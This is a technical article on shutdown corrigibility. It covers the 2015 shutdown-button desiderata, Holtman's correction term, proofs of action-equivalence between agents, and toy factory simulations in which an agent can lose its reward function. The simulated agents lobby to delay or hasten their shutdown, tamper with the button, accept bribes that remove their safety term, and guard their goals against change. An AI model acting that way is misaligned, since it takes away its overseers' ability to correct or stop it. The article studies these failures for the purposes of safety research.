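# Weak equivalence between agents: comparing corrigible agents that may lose their utility function

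## Agents whose reward function is part of the world

An artificial agent is corrigible if it does not resist authorised attempts to shut it down or change its goals. One way to prove that an agent has this safety property is to show that it always chooses the same actions as a second agent whose behaviour people already accept. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) proves results of this kind for agents that can foresee changes to their own goals. The proofs assume that the agents never actually lose those goals. Holtman wrote that proofs without this assumption would probably have to start from a weaker equivalence between agents, and he left open how to define one.

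A weak equivalence here is any relation between two agents that is weaker than taking the same action in every state. There is no standard definition. Any definition needs a model in which an agent can lose its goals, and many common models of agents don't allow this.

### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigibility". It starts from agents that maximise the expected value of a utility function $U$. Such an agent will usually achieve more of $U$ if it goes on maximising $U$ in the future, so it has a reason to stop anyone from replacing $U$. It has this reason even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the replacement by $U$ too.

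To study the problem in miniature, Soares and colleagues took the crudest form of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. The programmers have a first and possibly flawed statement of their aims, the normal utility function $U_N$, and a second function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into one function $U$ that meets five desiderata:

1. $U$ must give the agent an incentive to shut down once somebody presses the button.
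2. $U$ must not give the agent an incentive to prevent the press.
3. $U$ must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. $U$ must give the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent should maximise $U_N$.

Holtman added a sixth requirement, that $U$ must give the agent an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for its shutdown behaviour to be at least minimally successful.

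Later work still evaluates designs against the list. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a theorem that a certain design meets the first three desiderata and the fifth within a single step. The third desideratum is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, leaves it out of his version of the problem because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues were considering a different case, in which an agent that gains a great deal from being off might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press the shutdown button.

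The word "corrigibility" has a second use, for agents that keep learning what people want. In *New paper*, a forum post announcing his results, Holtman called the property discussed here "button-corrigibility" to distinguish the two uses.

### Two results from 2015 that compare agents

Soares and colleagues worked with three time steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which ($o$) and takes a final action $a_2$. Simply switching from $U_N$ to $U_S$ at the press does not work. If shutting down pays too little, the agent will accept a cost in order to prevent the press, and if it pays too much, the agent will accept a cost in order to cause it. So they added a correction term $f$, following an idea of Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors:

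$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o \notin \text{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o \in \text{Press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N \mid O\notin \text{Press};a_1]-E[U_S \mid O\in \text{Press};a_1]$$

The first part of $f$ gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press. The second part subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Both branches then have the same expected value, so the agent gains nothing by making either more likely.

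Theorem 3 states that a $U$-agent that has observed the press acts like a $U_S$-agent. This is because $f$ depends only on $a_1$, which has already been chosen, so it adds the same constant to the value of every option for $a_2$. Theorem 5 states that before the press, the $U$-agent chooses $a_1$ exactly like a $U_N$-agent that believes nobody will press the button, because the expected value of $U$ equals $E[U_N \mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]$ however likely the press is. If no press follows, it also chooses $a_2$ exactly like a $U_N$-agent.

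A proof of this kind shows that an agent shares the comparison agent's faults as well as its virtues. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so a $U_N$-agent that is certain the button won't be pressed values the arm at 10 and builds it. The $U$-agent does the same. Theorem 5 still holds, but the agent has arranged its own shutdown, which violates desideratum 3.

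Desideratum 4 also fails. By the same theorem, the agent will not give up any amount of $U_N$, however small, to make sure that the machinery it builds obeys a shutdown command. Holtman attributes part of this failure to the 2015 model, in which nothing can happen to $U$ itself, so the agent never needs to protect it.

### The car factory

Holtman tests his own agents in a toy universe where an agent runs a factory that can build petrol or electric cars in each time step. The people there prefer petrol cars at first, gradually discover their disadvantages, and at the end of step 6 press a button that means "stop making petrol cars". A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the button press and −2 after it. An electric car is always worth 1. The agent can also divert capacity into lobbying, which takes one car's worth of capacity per step and makes people press the button earlier or later.

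| Action in one time step | Reward before the press | Reward after the press |
|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby, either way | 18 | −18 |
| Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A parameter sets the agent's lobbying power, which is the number of steps by which one act of lobbying moves the press. The factory runs for 25 steps, and the agent discounts the future by a factor $\gamma = 0.9$ per step. Holtman makes the agent maximally intelligent by letting it consult a perfect simulation of its own universe.

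With no lobbying power, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on. With any lobbying power, it lobbies to delay the button press. At a power of 0.2, it lobbies once to gain a seventh step of building petrol cars. At a power of 5, it lobbies every fifth step and the button is never pressed. The agent meets desideratum 1 because it always obeys the button when pressed, but its lobbying means it fails desideratum 2.

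Thorstad objects that the general argument for such behaviour needs further premises about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. The factory example specifies both. A step of petrol production gives 10 more reward than a step of electric production, and lobbying reduces reward by 2. The example therefore shows how the incentive arises, but not how common such goals would be.

Adjusting the rewards could remove the incentive. If an electric car is worth 2 after the press, the agent gains nothing from a delay and stops lobbying. At 1.5 it still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. But the designers would have to know the right number before they start the agent. If they wait and choose it at the time of the press, the agent has a reason to lobby them about that choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent compute the balance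 itself at the moment of the press.

### Putting the reward function inside the universe

The usual model treats the reward function as something outside the universe that the agent acts in. Write $x$ for the state of that universe, $p_x(x,a,y)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $x$ to $y$, and $R_x(x,y)$ for the reward of that step. The agent chooses

$$\pi^*_x(x)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{y}p_x(x,a,y)\big(R_x(x,y)+\gamma V_x(y)\big)$$

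where $V_x(y)$ is the discounted reward that it can expect from $y$ onwards if it always chooses the best action. Holtman calls such a reward function "Platonic". No process in the universe can damage it, so this agent spends nothing on protecting it, however intelligent it is.

In a real agent, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out, some physical system computes the reward, and that system is a modifiable part of the world. Holtman's model includes the reward function in the world state, written $rx$, where $r$ is the reward function that the agent currently has and $x$ is everything else. The state one step later is $sy$, and the agent has kept its reward function if $s=r$. The probabilities $p(rx,a,sy)$ cover every process in the universe, including the people, their institutions and any machines that the agent builds. Each state contains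 a complete record of the states before it. A world line is one possible sequence of such states.

The agent in state $rx$ maximises the reward function that it finds there:

$$\pi^*(rx)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{sy}p(rx,a,sy)\big(r(rx,sy)+\gamma V(r,sy)\big)$$

$$V(r_c,rx)=\sum_{sy}p(rx,a^*,sy)\left[r_c(rx,sy)+\gamma V(r_c,sy)\right]\quad\text{with } a^*=\pi^*(rx)$$

$V$ takes two reward functions. The $r$ inside the state determines what the agent does there, through $\pi^*(rx)$. The $r_c$ in front, the "current" function, scores the result and stays the same at every future step when the formula is expanded. If a successor ends up with another function $s$, the formula correctly models the successor as pursuing $s$ but scores its actions by $r_c$.

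The change is scored by $r_c$ because the current agent makes the choice, and that agent maximises $r_c$. Suppose a change to the factory agent, before the press, makes an electric car worth 3. The successor builds ten electric cars per step and earns 30 by its own function. By $r_c$ it earns 10, while an unchanged agent would have earned 20, so the change loses 10 per step. If the change were scored by the successor's function, it would gain 10 per step, and the agent would have a reason to welcome any rewrite that inflated the reward values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls an agent that plans in Holtman's way "realistic".

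An agent whose reward function is part of the world has an incentive to keep that function, which can either hurt or help corrigibility. In one example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a rock-gathering agent protects its reward function by avoiding the user who might change it. But if the reward function contains the shutdown behaviour, the same incentive leads the agent to preserve that behaviour, which the 2015 agent had no incentive to do.

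Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also splits the state into the agent's goal and the rest. He suggests that Holtman's design, like an earlier one, has problems once the state includes the agent or the shutdown signals. This is only partly fair, since Holtman's states contain both the reward function and the button, though they leave out the rest of the agent's machinery, such as its planning procedure.

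### The reward function and its correction term

For the factory, $R_N$ gives 2 for each new petrol car and 1 for each new electric car, and $R_S$ gives −2 and 1. These functions score single steps; the utility functions of 2015 correspond to their discounted sums over time. Holtman combines them into the full reward function $R$:

$$R(rx,sy)=\begin{cases}R'_N(rx,sy) & \text{before the press}\\ R_S(rx,sy)+f(rx) & \text{in the step just after the press}\\ R_S(rx,sy) & \text{in every later step}\end{cases}$$

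Here $R'_N$ is $R_N$ plus an optional safety term $g$. The lobbying agent described above has $f=0$ and $g=0$. The correction term that Holtman settled on is

$$f_c(rx)=V(R'_N,\,R'_N x)-V(R_S,\,R_S x)$$

The first term is the value that an agent with the reward function $R'_N$ would achieve from this point on, measured by $R'_N$. It compensates the agent for everything it loses because of the press. The second term is the value that an $R_S$-agent would achieve from the same point, measured by $R_S$. Subtracting it cancels the rewards that come after the press, so they give the agent no reason to make the press happen sooner.

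The following calculation, which is not in Holtman's paper, shows the effect. Let the factory run forever, with $g=0$. Building ten petrol cars in every step is then worth $20/(1-0.9)=200$ by $R_N$, and building ten electric cars is worth 100 by $R_S$, so $f_c=100$. Suppose that the press will follow the current step and that lobbying now would delay it by one step. Without the correction, not lobbying is worth $20+0.9\times100=110$ to the agent, and lobbying is worth $18+0.9\times(20+0.9\times100)=117$. With the correction, the situation just after the press is worth 200 instead of 100. Not lobbying is then worth $20+0.9\times200=200$, and lobbying is worth $18+0.9\times(20+0.9\times200)=198$. Lobbying therefore leaves the agent worse off by 2, the value of the car it did not build.

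The simulations give the same result. At lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, the agent with $f_c$ never lobbies. It builds petrol cars for six steps, lets the button be pressed and then builds electric cars.

Holtman ran the 2015 correction term in the same universe, where it did worse. That term is the value the agent would have expected given no press. If the agent can predict the press with certainty, "no press" has probability zero, and the value conditioned on it is undefined. Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, and the agent lobbied for delay. When he dropped the conditions from the formula, agents with a power of 1 or above lobbied for an earlier press, because this version goes back to the last action before the press. Nine petrol cars count 2 each under one function and −2 each under the other, so the agent gets a bonus of 36 and tries to collect it early.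 $f_c$ avoids both faults because it starts from the state in which the press has just happened.

An agent with $f_c$ can still fail desideratum 3. In a version of the coin example, the agent can build the arm and then gamble for double production, with the arm pressing the button if the agent loses. An agent with the 2015 term gambles at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, from 0.3 up. An agent with $f_c$ refuses at 0.3 and 0.4, is indifferent at 0.5 and gambles above that. It judges the odds correctly, but it does not mind that the arm will press the button. Holtman's physical remedy is to ensure that such an arm takes substantial resources to build.

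Indifference to the button press also makes the agent plan poorly for what comes afterwards. One simulated agent spends the last step before the press improving a petrol line that it will never use. Another will not give up a single car to stop a process that will disable electric production, and after the press it produces nothing. The second case led Holtman to the sixth desideratum. He meets it by including in $g$ a penalty of 10,000 for any state where an $R_S$-agent could no longer reach a minimum value.

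### Losing the reward function

In this model, an agent can lose its goals through an ordinary change of state. Loss occurs when the reward function in the world state changes, meaning the universe moves from $rx$ to $sy$ with $s\neq r$. A world state is intact if it has the form $Rx$, where $R$ is the agent's original reward function.

In Holtman's model, pressing the button changes $x$ and therefore which line of $R$ applies. The agent keeps the same $R$, so the press does not cause a loss. A loss is always a change to the function that contains the shutdown behaviour. In Hudson's model, by contrast, an authorised correction replaces the goal, so even a legitimate update changes the goal component of the state.

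Losing its utility function need not change what an agent does. At step 3 of one set of simulations, Holtman offered the $f_c$ agent an action that rewrites the value of an electric car in $R_N$ while producing the usual number of cars. The agent was indifferent when the new value was below 2, because its successor would still build petrol cars until the button was pressed, and it declined the action when the new value was 2 or more. Both kinds of rewrite count as a loss, though only the second could change which cars the successor builds.

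An agent can lose its reward function through outside interference or by its own choice, and Holtman illustrates each case with an imaginary animal. The Unstoppable Weasel gets into the agent's computing core and scrambles the reward function by chewing the wiring, which the agent cannot prevent. The Bribal Cat offers the agent new petrol cars if it replaces $f_c$ with zero. In the simulations, the agent turns down four cars but accepts six because, under its current reward function $R$, six cars outweigh the damage its successor will do. The successor then lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman's proofs exclude both cases with constraint (C1), which requires the agents to always choose actions that leave their reward function unchanged.

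## Demanding the same action in every state

The strictest standard for calling two agents the same requires them to choose the same action in every situation. Holtman uses this standard to compare the corrigible agent before the button press with an agent that pursues only $R'_N$, and after the press with an agent that pursues only $R_S$. He proves that the choices are equal under three constraints, including (C1). Without (C1), the agents can choose differently even while both still have their original reward functions.

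### The three equalities

Write $\pi^*_p(rx)$ for the action that an agent chooses in world state $rx$. The subscript $p$ stands for a rule about ties, which comes up shortly. Holtman requires the following for every $x$:

$$\text{button just pressed in } x\ \Rightarrow\ \pi^*_p(Rx)=\pi^*_p(R_Sx)\tag{D1.1}$$

$$\text{button pressed earlier in } x\ \Rightarrow\ \pi^*_p(Rx)=\pi^*_p(R_Sx)\tag{D1.2}$$

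$$\text{button not pressed in } x\ \Rightarrow\ \pi^*_p(Rx)=\pi^*_p(R'_Nx)\tag{D5}$$

Equalities (D1.1) and (D1.2) express desideratum 1, that the agent shuts down after a press, and (D5) expresses desideratum 5, that it otherwise pursues its normal goal. Desideratum 1 needs two equalities because the agent receives the correction term $f_c$ only in the step just after the press.

The two sides of each equality refer to different world states. In (D1.2), the left side has an agent with the function $R$ in state $Rx$, and the right side has an agent with the function $R_S$ in state $R_Sx$. The states differ only in the function stored in the agent, so the factory, the people, the button and the past are the same in both. The equality also covers states that neither agent would ever reach.

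### Actions that leave the reward function alone

An agent that plans in the way described so far may replace its reward function with an equivalent one. Holtman offered the factory agent an action that changes the value of a petrol car in $R_S$, which is normally −2. When the new value was 0.5, the agent was indifferent, because its successor would still build electric cars, which are worth 1, after the button press. When the new value was 1 or more, the agent declined. An indifferent agent could make a long series of such rewrites, and a proof would have to show that each was harmless.

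To avoid this, he defines a set of actions that "do not touch the utility". With $W_r$ for the set of all possible reward functions and $W$ for the set of all world states,

$$a\in dntu(x)\iff \forall r\in W_r,\ \forall sy\in W:\ p(rx,a,sy)>0\Rightarrow s=r$$

An action belongs to this set if the agent is certain to have the same reward function afterwards. The action must not contain a command that changes the function, and it must stop any other process that might change it, so doing nothing is outside the set if something is about to damage the agent's memory. The set can be empty. Since the definition covers every $r$, the set depends only on $x$ and is the same for an $R$-agent and an $R_S$-agent.

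The agent in the proofs still maximises discounted reward. Let $V_p$ be $V$ with $\pi^*_p$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write

$$G_{r_c}(rx,sy)=r_c(rx,sy)+\gamma V_p(r_c,sy)$$

for the value of the step from $rx$ to $sy$ and everything after it, as scored by $r_c$. The agent chooses

$$\pi^*_p(rx)=\operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a\in A}\ \sum_{sy}p(rx,a,sy)\,G_r(rx,sy)$$

where $A$ is the set of all actions. If several actions share the highest value, the agent picks one from $dntu(x)$ if it can. If there is still a choice, it follows a fixed rule, such as taking the shortest command sequence that comes first in alphabetical order. The fixed rule is necessary because the equalities are about actions. Two agents could give the same two actions a value of 18 and still pick different ones.

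This rule only breaks ties. If an action outside $dntu(x)$ is worth even slightly more than the rest, the agent takes it. The proofs therefore need the preservation constraint:

$$\forall r\in\{R,R'_N,R_S\},\ \forall x:\quad \pi^*_p(rx)\in dntu(x)\tag{C1}$$

Holtman proves that, as long as the press has some chance of happening, the agent prefers an action that leaves $R_S$ alone to an otherwise identical action that materially changes it. Other rewards can outweigh this incentive, but (C1) allows no exceptions and also applies to the two comparison agents.

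### What the rewards and the physics must ignore

The other two constraints ensure that it makes no difference which of the three functions the agent has. The first is about rewards. For every $R_X$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ in $\{R'_N,R_S,R\}$, and all $x$ and $y$,

$$R_X(r_1x,r_1y)=R_X(r_2x,r_2y)\tag{C2}$$

A reward function must give the same events the same score, whichever agent causes them. Functions that count cars do this. So does the correction term $f_c(rx)$, even though $r$ appears in its argument, because each of its two parts specifies its own reward function and takes only $x$ from the world state.

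The constraint on physics is similar. For all $x$, $y$ and $a$,

$$p(Rx,a,Ry)=p(R'_Nx,a,R'_Ny)=p(R_Sx,a,R_Sy)\tag{C3}$$

Condition (C3) requires that if an $R$-agent and an $R_S$-agent take the same action in the same surroundings, each result must be equally likely for both. Real hardware can't satisfy this perfectly, because a device could in principle measure which function the agent's computing core contains. Holtman argues that shielding and noise generators could make the difference undetectable in practice. Without (C3), an agent may gain from what he calls virtual self-sabotage, building a device that would hinder an $R_S$-agent but not itself.

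Both constraints apply only to steps in which the agent keeps its reward function. In (C3), $R$ is followed by $R$ and $R_S$ by $R_S$. Neither constraint limits what happens once the function has changed. This doesn't matter while (C1) holds, because the agents then never choose an action that could change their reward function.

### The line that depends on (C1)

The proof begins by shortening the formula for the agent's choice:

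$$\begin{aligned}\pi^*_p(rx)&=\operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a\in A}\sum_{sy}p(rx,a,sy)\,G_r(rx,sy)\\&=\operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a\in A}\sum_{y}p(rx,a,ry)\,G_r(rx,ry)\qquad\leftarrow\text{by (C1)}\end{aligned}$$

The sum in the first line covers every possible next state $sy$. The sum in the second line covers only states $ry$, in which the agent still has $r$. This is the line where (C1) removes every branch with a changed reward function. The formula for the value becomes shorter in the same way:

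$$V_p(r_c,rx)=\sum_{y}p(rx,\pi^*_p(rx),ry)\,G_{r_c}(rx,ry)$$

This is correct for $V_p$ because the formula follows only the action the agent will choose, and under (C1) that action has no chance of changing the function.

The formula for the choice needs more care because it compares all the actions, including those the agent will reject. The missing terms can change the outcome if they are negative, although Holtman writes that they cannot. In an example that is not in his paper, a safe action earns 10, and a risky action has an even chance of earning 30 with the function intact or −20 with a changed function. Nothing happens afterwards. The full formula gives 10 for the safe action and 5 for the risky one, so the agent chooses the safe action, as (C1) requires. The short formula leaves out the −20 and gives the risky action 15, so an agent using it chooses the risky action.

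The gap is easy to close by restricting the choice to $dntu(x)$:

$$\pi^*_p(rx)=\operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a\in dntu(x)}\ \sum_{y}p(rx,a,ry)\,G_r(rx,ry)$$

(C1) ensures that the agent chooses an action from this set, and the missing terms have probability zero for actions in it. The set is the same for all three agents, so the rest of the proof works as before.

### The proof, from the last period to the first

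**After the press, (D1.2).** Take a state $x$ in which somebody pressed the button at an earlier step.

1. Write $\pi^*_p(Rx)$ in its short form. Through $G_R$, it contains terms $V_p(R,Ry)$ for the states one step later.
2. Replace each of these with its own short form, do the same for the terms that appear inside it, and continue. Apart from $\gamma$ and the operators, only probabilities $p(R\bar x,\bar a,R\bar y)$ and rewards $R(R\bar x,R\bar y)$ remain, where the bars mark later states and actions.
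3. Use (C3) to replace every $p(R\bar x,\bar a,R\bar y)$ with $p(R_S\bar x,\bar a,R_S\bar y)$, which has the same value.
4. The press is in the past in all of these states, so the last line of $R$ applies throughout and $R(R\bar x,R\bar y)=R_S(R\bar x,R\bar y)$. By (C2), this equals $R_S(R_S\bar x,R_S\bar y)$.
5. The result is the expansion of $\pi^*_p(R_Sx)$. Both agents therefore solve the same problem, and the fixed rule for ties makes them pick the same action.

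In a universe with a last time step, such as the simulated factory, the expansion ends there. In an endless universe it is infinitely long, and bounded rewards with $\gamma<1$ are enough to keep the sums finite. The same substitutions in the formula for the value give a result that the next part of the proof needs:

$$V_p(R,Rx)=V_p(R_S,R_Sx)\quad\text{if the press was earlier}\tag{E1.2}$$

**Just after the press, (D1.1).** The agent now receives $f_c$ as well as $R_S$:

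$$\pi^*_p(Rx)=\operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a\in dntu(x)}\sum_y p(Rx,a,Ry)\big(R_S(Rx,Ry)+f_c(Rx)+\gamma V_p(R,Ry)\big)$$

One step later the press is in the past, so (E1.2) allows $V_p(R_S,R_Sy)$ to replace $V_p(R,Ry)$. The term $f_c(Rx)$ does not depend on the action or on what follows it. For an action in $dntu(x)$ the probabilities in the sum add up to 1, so $f_c$ raises or lowers the value of each action by the same amount. It can't change which action is best, and the formula can drop it. What remains in the brackets is $R_S(Rx,Ry)+\gamma V_p(R_S,R_Sy)$. By (C2), this equals $G_{R_S}(R_Sx,R_Sy)$, and by (C3), $p(Rx,a,Ry)$ equals $p(R_Sx,a,R_Sy)$. Therefore

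$$\pi^*_p(Rx)=\operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a\in dntu(x)}\sum_y p(R_Sx,a,R_Sy)\,G_{R_S}(R_Sx,R_Sy)=\pi^*_p(R_Sx)$$

which proves (D1.1).

So far the proof would work with any correction term that depends only on $x$. The particular form of $f_c$ matters for the value of the state. The agent acts like an $R_S$-agent from here on, so it earns what an $R_S$-agent earns, plus $f_c$:

$$V_p(R,Rx)=V_p(R_S,R_Sx)+\big[V_p(R'_N,R'_Nx)-V_p(R_S,R_Sx)\big]=V_p(R'_N,R'_Nx)\tag{E1.1}$$

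At the moment of the press, the agent values its situation exactly as an $R'_N$-agent would.

**Before the press, (D5).** The expansion of $\pi^*_p(Rx)$ now follows each world line forward and stops at the first state in which somebody has just pressed the button. Up to that state, $R$ equals $R'_N$, so we can use (C3) and (C2) to replace every probability and reward with the corresponding one for an $R'_N$-agent. At the stopping state, we use (E1.1) to replace $V_p(R,R\bar x)$ with $V_p(R'_N,R'_N\bar x)$. If nobody presses the button on a world line, the expansion and substitutions continue forever. The result is the expansion of $\pi^*_p(R'_Nx)$.

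The proof for a single decision therefore relies on the short formula at every later decision. The calculation of what to do now includes the possibility that the agent loses its utility function ten steps later.

### What the equalities guarantee

Choosing the same action in every state gives the agents the same probabilities for whole histories, by a short argument that Holtman does not spell out. If an $R$-agent and an $R_S$-agent start after the press in the same surroundings $x$, they choose the same action. By (C3), each possible $y$ is then as likely to follow with one agent as with the other, and by (C1) both agents keep their own functions. The same holds at every later step. Every possible history of the surroundings is therefore equally likely with either agent, so the two build the same numbers of cars and cause the same accidents with the same probabilities. Any differences between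 the agents are in their own memory, so nobody has to decide which differences would be important. The same is true of an $R$-agent and an $R'_N$-agent until somebody presses the button.

How useful this is depends on the comparison agent. In one set of simulations, Holtman let the agent itself press or disable the button at step 3, with a side effect on that step's car production. When either action reduced production by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. When production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and when production rose by 1 per cent, it either pressed the button or disabled it. An $R'_N$-agent would do the same, since it has a reason to want more cars and no reason to care about the button. So (D5) holds even when both agents tamper with the button.

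Holtman therefore relies on engineering to meet desiderata 2 and 3. In one of his designs, an operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that lets it keep using $R_N$. If the messages stop, the agent's computing core treats this as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and it would have to give up far more than a few cars to do so. Holtman also notes that a later paper of his describes an agent that provably meets all six desiderata and still lobbies for other reasons.

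The equalities also assume that the agent starts with exactly the function $R$. In the discussion below *New paper*, a commenter called this an extraordinarily strong assumption for trained systems, since training may not produce the intended goal. Holtman agreed that training might lose some accuracy. He would rather add the correction to the finished agent, but he did not know how to do so for a neural network.

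### The Weasel and the Cat

A commenter in the same discussion worried that an agent might work out how to disable a correction added in this way. Holtman had pointed out that the agent may well know how to disable the safety layer, but the layer gives it an incentive not to. He made an exception for agents that succumb to an attack, the case (C1) excludes.

Just before the Unstoppable Weasel scrambles the reward function, $dntu(x)$ is empty, so no agent can satisfy (C1). Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in this universe.

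Exact equality could still hold despite the Weasel, though. Suppose that the Weasel leaves the same scrambled function in an $R$-agent as in an $R_S$-agent, with the same probabilities. Between the press and the attack, the two agents expect the same future and score it in the same way, so they choose the same actions. After the attack, they still act alike because they have the same function, but neither reliably obeys anyone, so equality with a comparison agent is reassuring only while the comparison agent is itself acceptable.

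Just before step 3, the Bribal Cat offers the agent petrol cars for the removal of $f_c$, which the agent can accept or refuse. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refuses 4 cars and accepts 6. Each car is worth 2 in reward, so accepting must lose the agent between 8 and 12 in reward before counting the bribe. Most of this loss arises because the successor, without $f_c$, gives up one car per step for five steps to lobby. The lobbying delays the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 9, but the original function $R$ does not reward the delay.

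Holtman then kept the bribe at 6 cars and varied the lobbying power. In several runs, the agent changed its behaviour before the Cat appeared.

| Lobbying power | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | The press comes at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Builds petrol cars | Takes the bribe | Step 9 |
| 1.5 | Lobbies twice for an earlier press | Takes the bribe | Step 3 |
| 2 | Lobbies twice for an earlier press | Builds electric cars | Step 2 |
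| 3 | Builds petrol cars, then lobbies once for an earlier press | Takes the bribe | Step 3 |
| 4 | Builds petrol cars, then lobbies once for an earlier press | Builds electric cars | Step 2 |

At a power of 1.5, two acts of lobbying move the press forward by three steps, so it comes immediately after the bribe. The successor then has no time to lobby for a delay. Holtman explains that the agent is putting its successor in a position where the successor's actions will score best by the original function.

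At a power of 2, the press comes before the Cat arrives, and the agent never takes the bribe. He does not discuss this run separately, but the correction term can explain it. After the press, $f_c$ credits the agent with everything an $R'_N$-agent would have earned, and an $R'_N$-agent could have taken the Cat's cars without giving up anything it values. Seen from step 1, six cars at step 3 are worth $0.9^2\times12=9.72$, and the agent loses $2+0.9\times2=3.8$ by lobbying twice. The agent therefore gets the value of the bribe without giving up its correction term. If $f_c$ did not include the cars, the agent would lose 3.8 by lobbying and gain nothing.

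In all four runs with early lobbying, (D5) fails while the agent still has $R$. An $R'_N$-agent gains nothing from an earlier press and would build ten petrol cars in each of the first two steps. Holtman calls the agent's concern for what its successor will do "very encouraging from a safety standpoint", because a subverted agent would do less damage by the original standard. But the agent limits the damage by bringing about its own button press, which desideratum 3 is supposed to rule out. He asks whether a clever attacker could exploit this incentive but doesn't answer the question. He also suggests rewarding the agent for raising an alarm when its successor is likely to lose the reward function. The agent might call for help even without this reward, if that made the attack less likely to succeed.

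(C1) can also fail because of the comparison agent alone. Suppose the Cat offers 4 cars, and an $R'_N$-agent, which has no $f_c$ to give up, can accept them with $R'_N$ intact. The $R'_N$-agent accepts and the $R$-agent refuses, so (D5) fails at step 3, even though the $R$-agent has kept its reward function and done nothing wrong. Accepting is outside $dntu(x)$ because it would change $R$, so the $R'_N$-agent's choice violates (C1). The offer also violates (C3), since the same action preserves one agent's function and changes the other's.

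### A penalty for changing

One way to make an agent more resistant to bribes is to charge it for any change to its function. Holtman defines

$$R'(rx,sy)=R(rx,sy)-\begin{cases}10{,}000 & \text{if } s\neq r\\ 0 & \text{if } s=r\end{cases}$$

When (C1) holds for both agents, an $R'$-agent acts like an $R$-agent, because the penalty is zero for every action in $dntu(x)$. With the Cat in the universe, the $R'$-agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The first 5,000 cars, worth 2 each, cancel the penalty, and the remaining margin is the same as without it. The penalty increases the bribe needed to make the agent give up its reward function by a fixed amount, so a large enough bribe still works. Against the Weasel, the penalty has no effect because it is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions as it did before.

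A larger penalty would make the agent give up even more to protect its utility function, but Holtman warns of two drawbacks. The agent may use a lot of resources to guard against very unlikely events, such as a giant meteorite. With a penalty of 10,000, it would give up a whole step of petrol production, worth 20, to remove a 1 in 500 chance of losing the function. It also becomes easy to extort. In his example, an attacker threatens to modify the function unless the agent hands over 2 cars. Two petrol cars are worth 4, so the penalty alone is reason enough to hand them over if the agent thinks the attacker has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of carrying out the threat.

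### Different actions before any loss

Exact equality can fail without a deliberate attacker or an agent that can influence its own shutdown, both of which the Cat's universe contains. The following example, which is not in Holtman's paper, has only two steps. Both come after the press, where (D1.2) requires an $R$-agent and an $R_S$-agent to choose the same action.

In the first step, the agent can choose $e$ or $d$. Action $e$ earns 10 but leaves a 0.2 chance that the agent loses its reward function. Action $d$ earns 9, because the agent uses some of its capacity to prevent the loss. In the second step, an agent that still has its reward function earns 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

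The two agents differ only after a loss, when a changed $R$-agent still earns 10 in the second step and a changed $R_S$-agent earns nothing. This could happen if a fault corrupts one part of the agent's memory. In the $R$-agent, that part holds the rule for the time before the press, which no longer matters. The $R_S$-agent stores the rule it is currently using there, so it stops producing anything after the fault.

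Each agent judges the second step by its original function:

| Agent | Value of $e$ | Value of $d$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$-agent | $10+0.9\times(0.8\times10+0.2\times10)=19$ | $9+0.9\times10=18$ | $e$ |
| $R_S$-agent | $10+0.9\times(0.8\times10+0.2\times0)=17.2$ | $9+0.9\times10=18$ | $d$ |

(C2) holds because both functions give the same scores to the same events. (C3) also holds, because each agent has a 0.8 chance of keeping its function after $e$ and is certain to keep it after $d$, and the physical results are the same in those cases. Only (C1) fails, because the $R$-agent chooses $e$, which is outside $dntu(x)$.

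The agents choose differently in the first step, when both still have their original functions. Four times out of five, the $R$-agent never loses its function, and its history still differs from that of the $R_S$-agent. They differ because the $R_S$-agent can foresee a loss that would be bad for it. If neither agent knew about the fault, both would value $e$ at 19 and $d$ at 18, and choose $e$. Holtman extends his proofs to agents that learn, which replace $p$ with an estimate based on experience, provided that the estimate is consistent enough. Two such agents might act alike for a long time and then diverge when they learn that a loss is possible.

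Reducing the chance of loss does not solve the problem by itself, because at any chance above zero the agents still disagree if prevention requires a small enough sacrifice. Let $q$ be the chance of loss and $c$ the amount an agent gives up for prevention. The $R_S$-agent expects to lose $0.9\times10\times q=9q$ if it does nothing, so it chooses prevention whenever $c<9q$. The $R$-agent loses nothing through the fault and never chooses prevention. With $c=1$, the agents disagree only if $q$ is above one ninth. At $q=0.05$ they both choose $e$, so the equality can hold in a state where (C1) fails.

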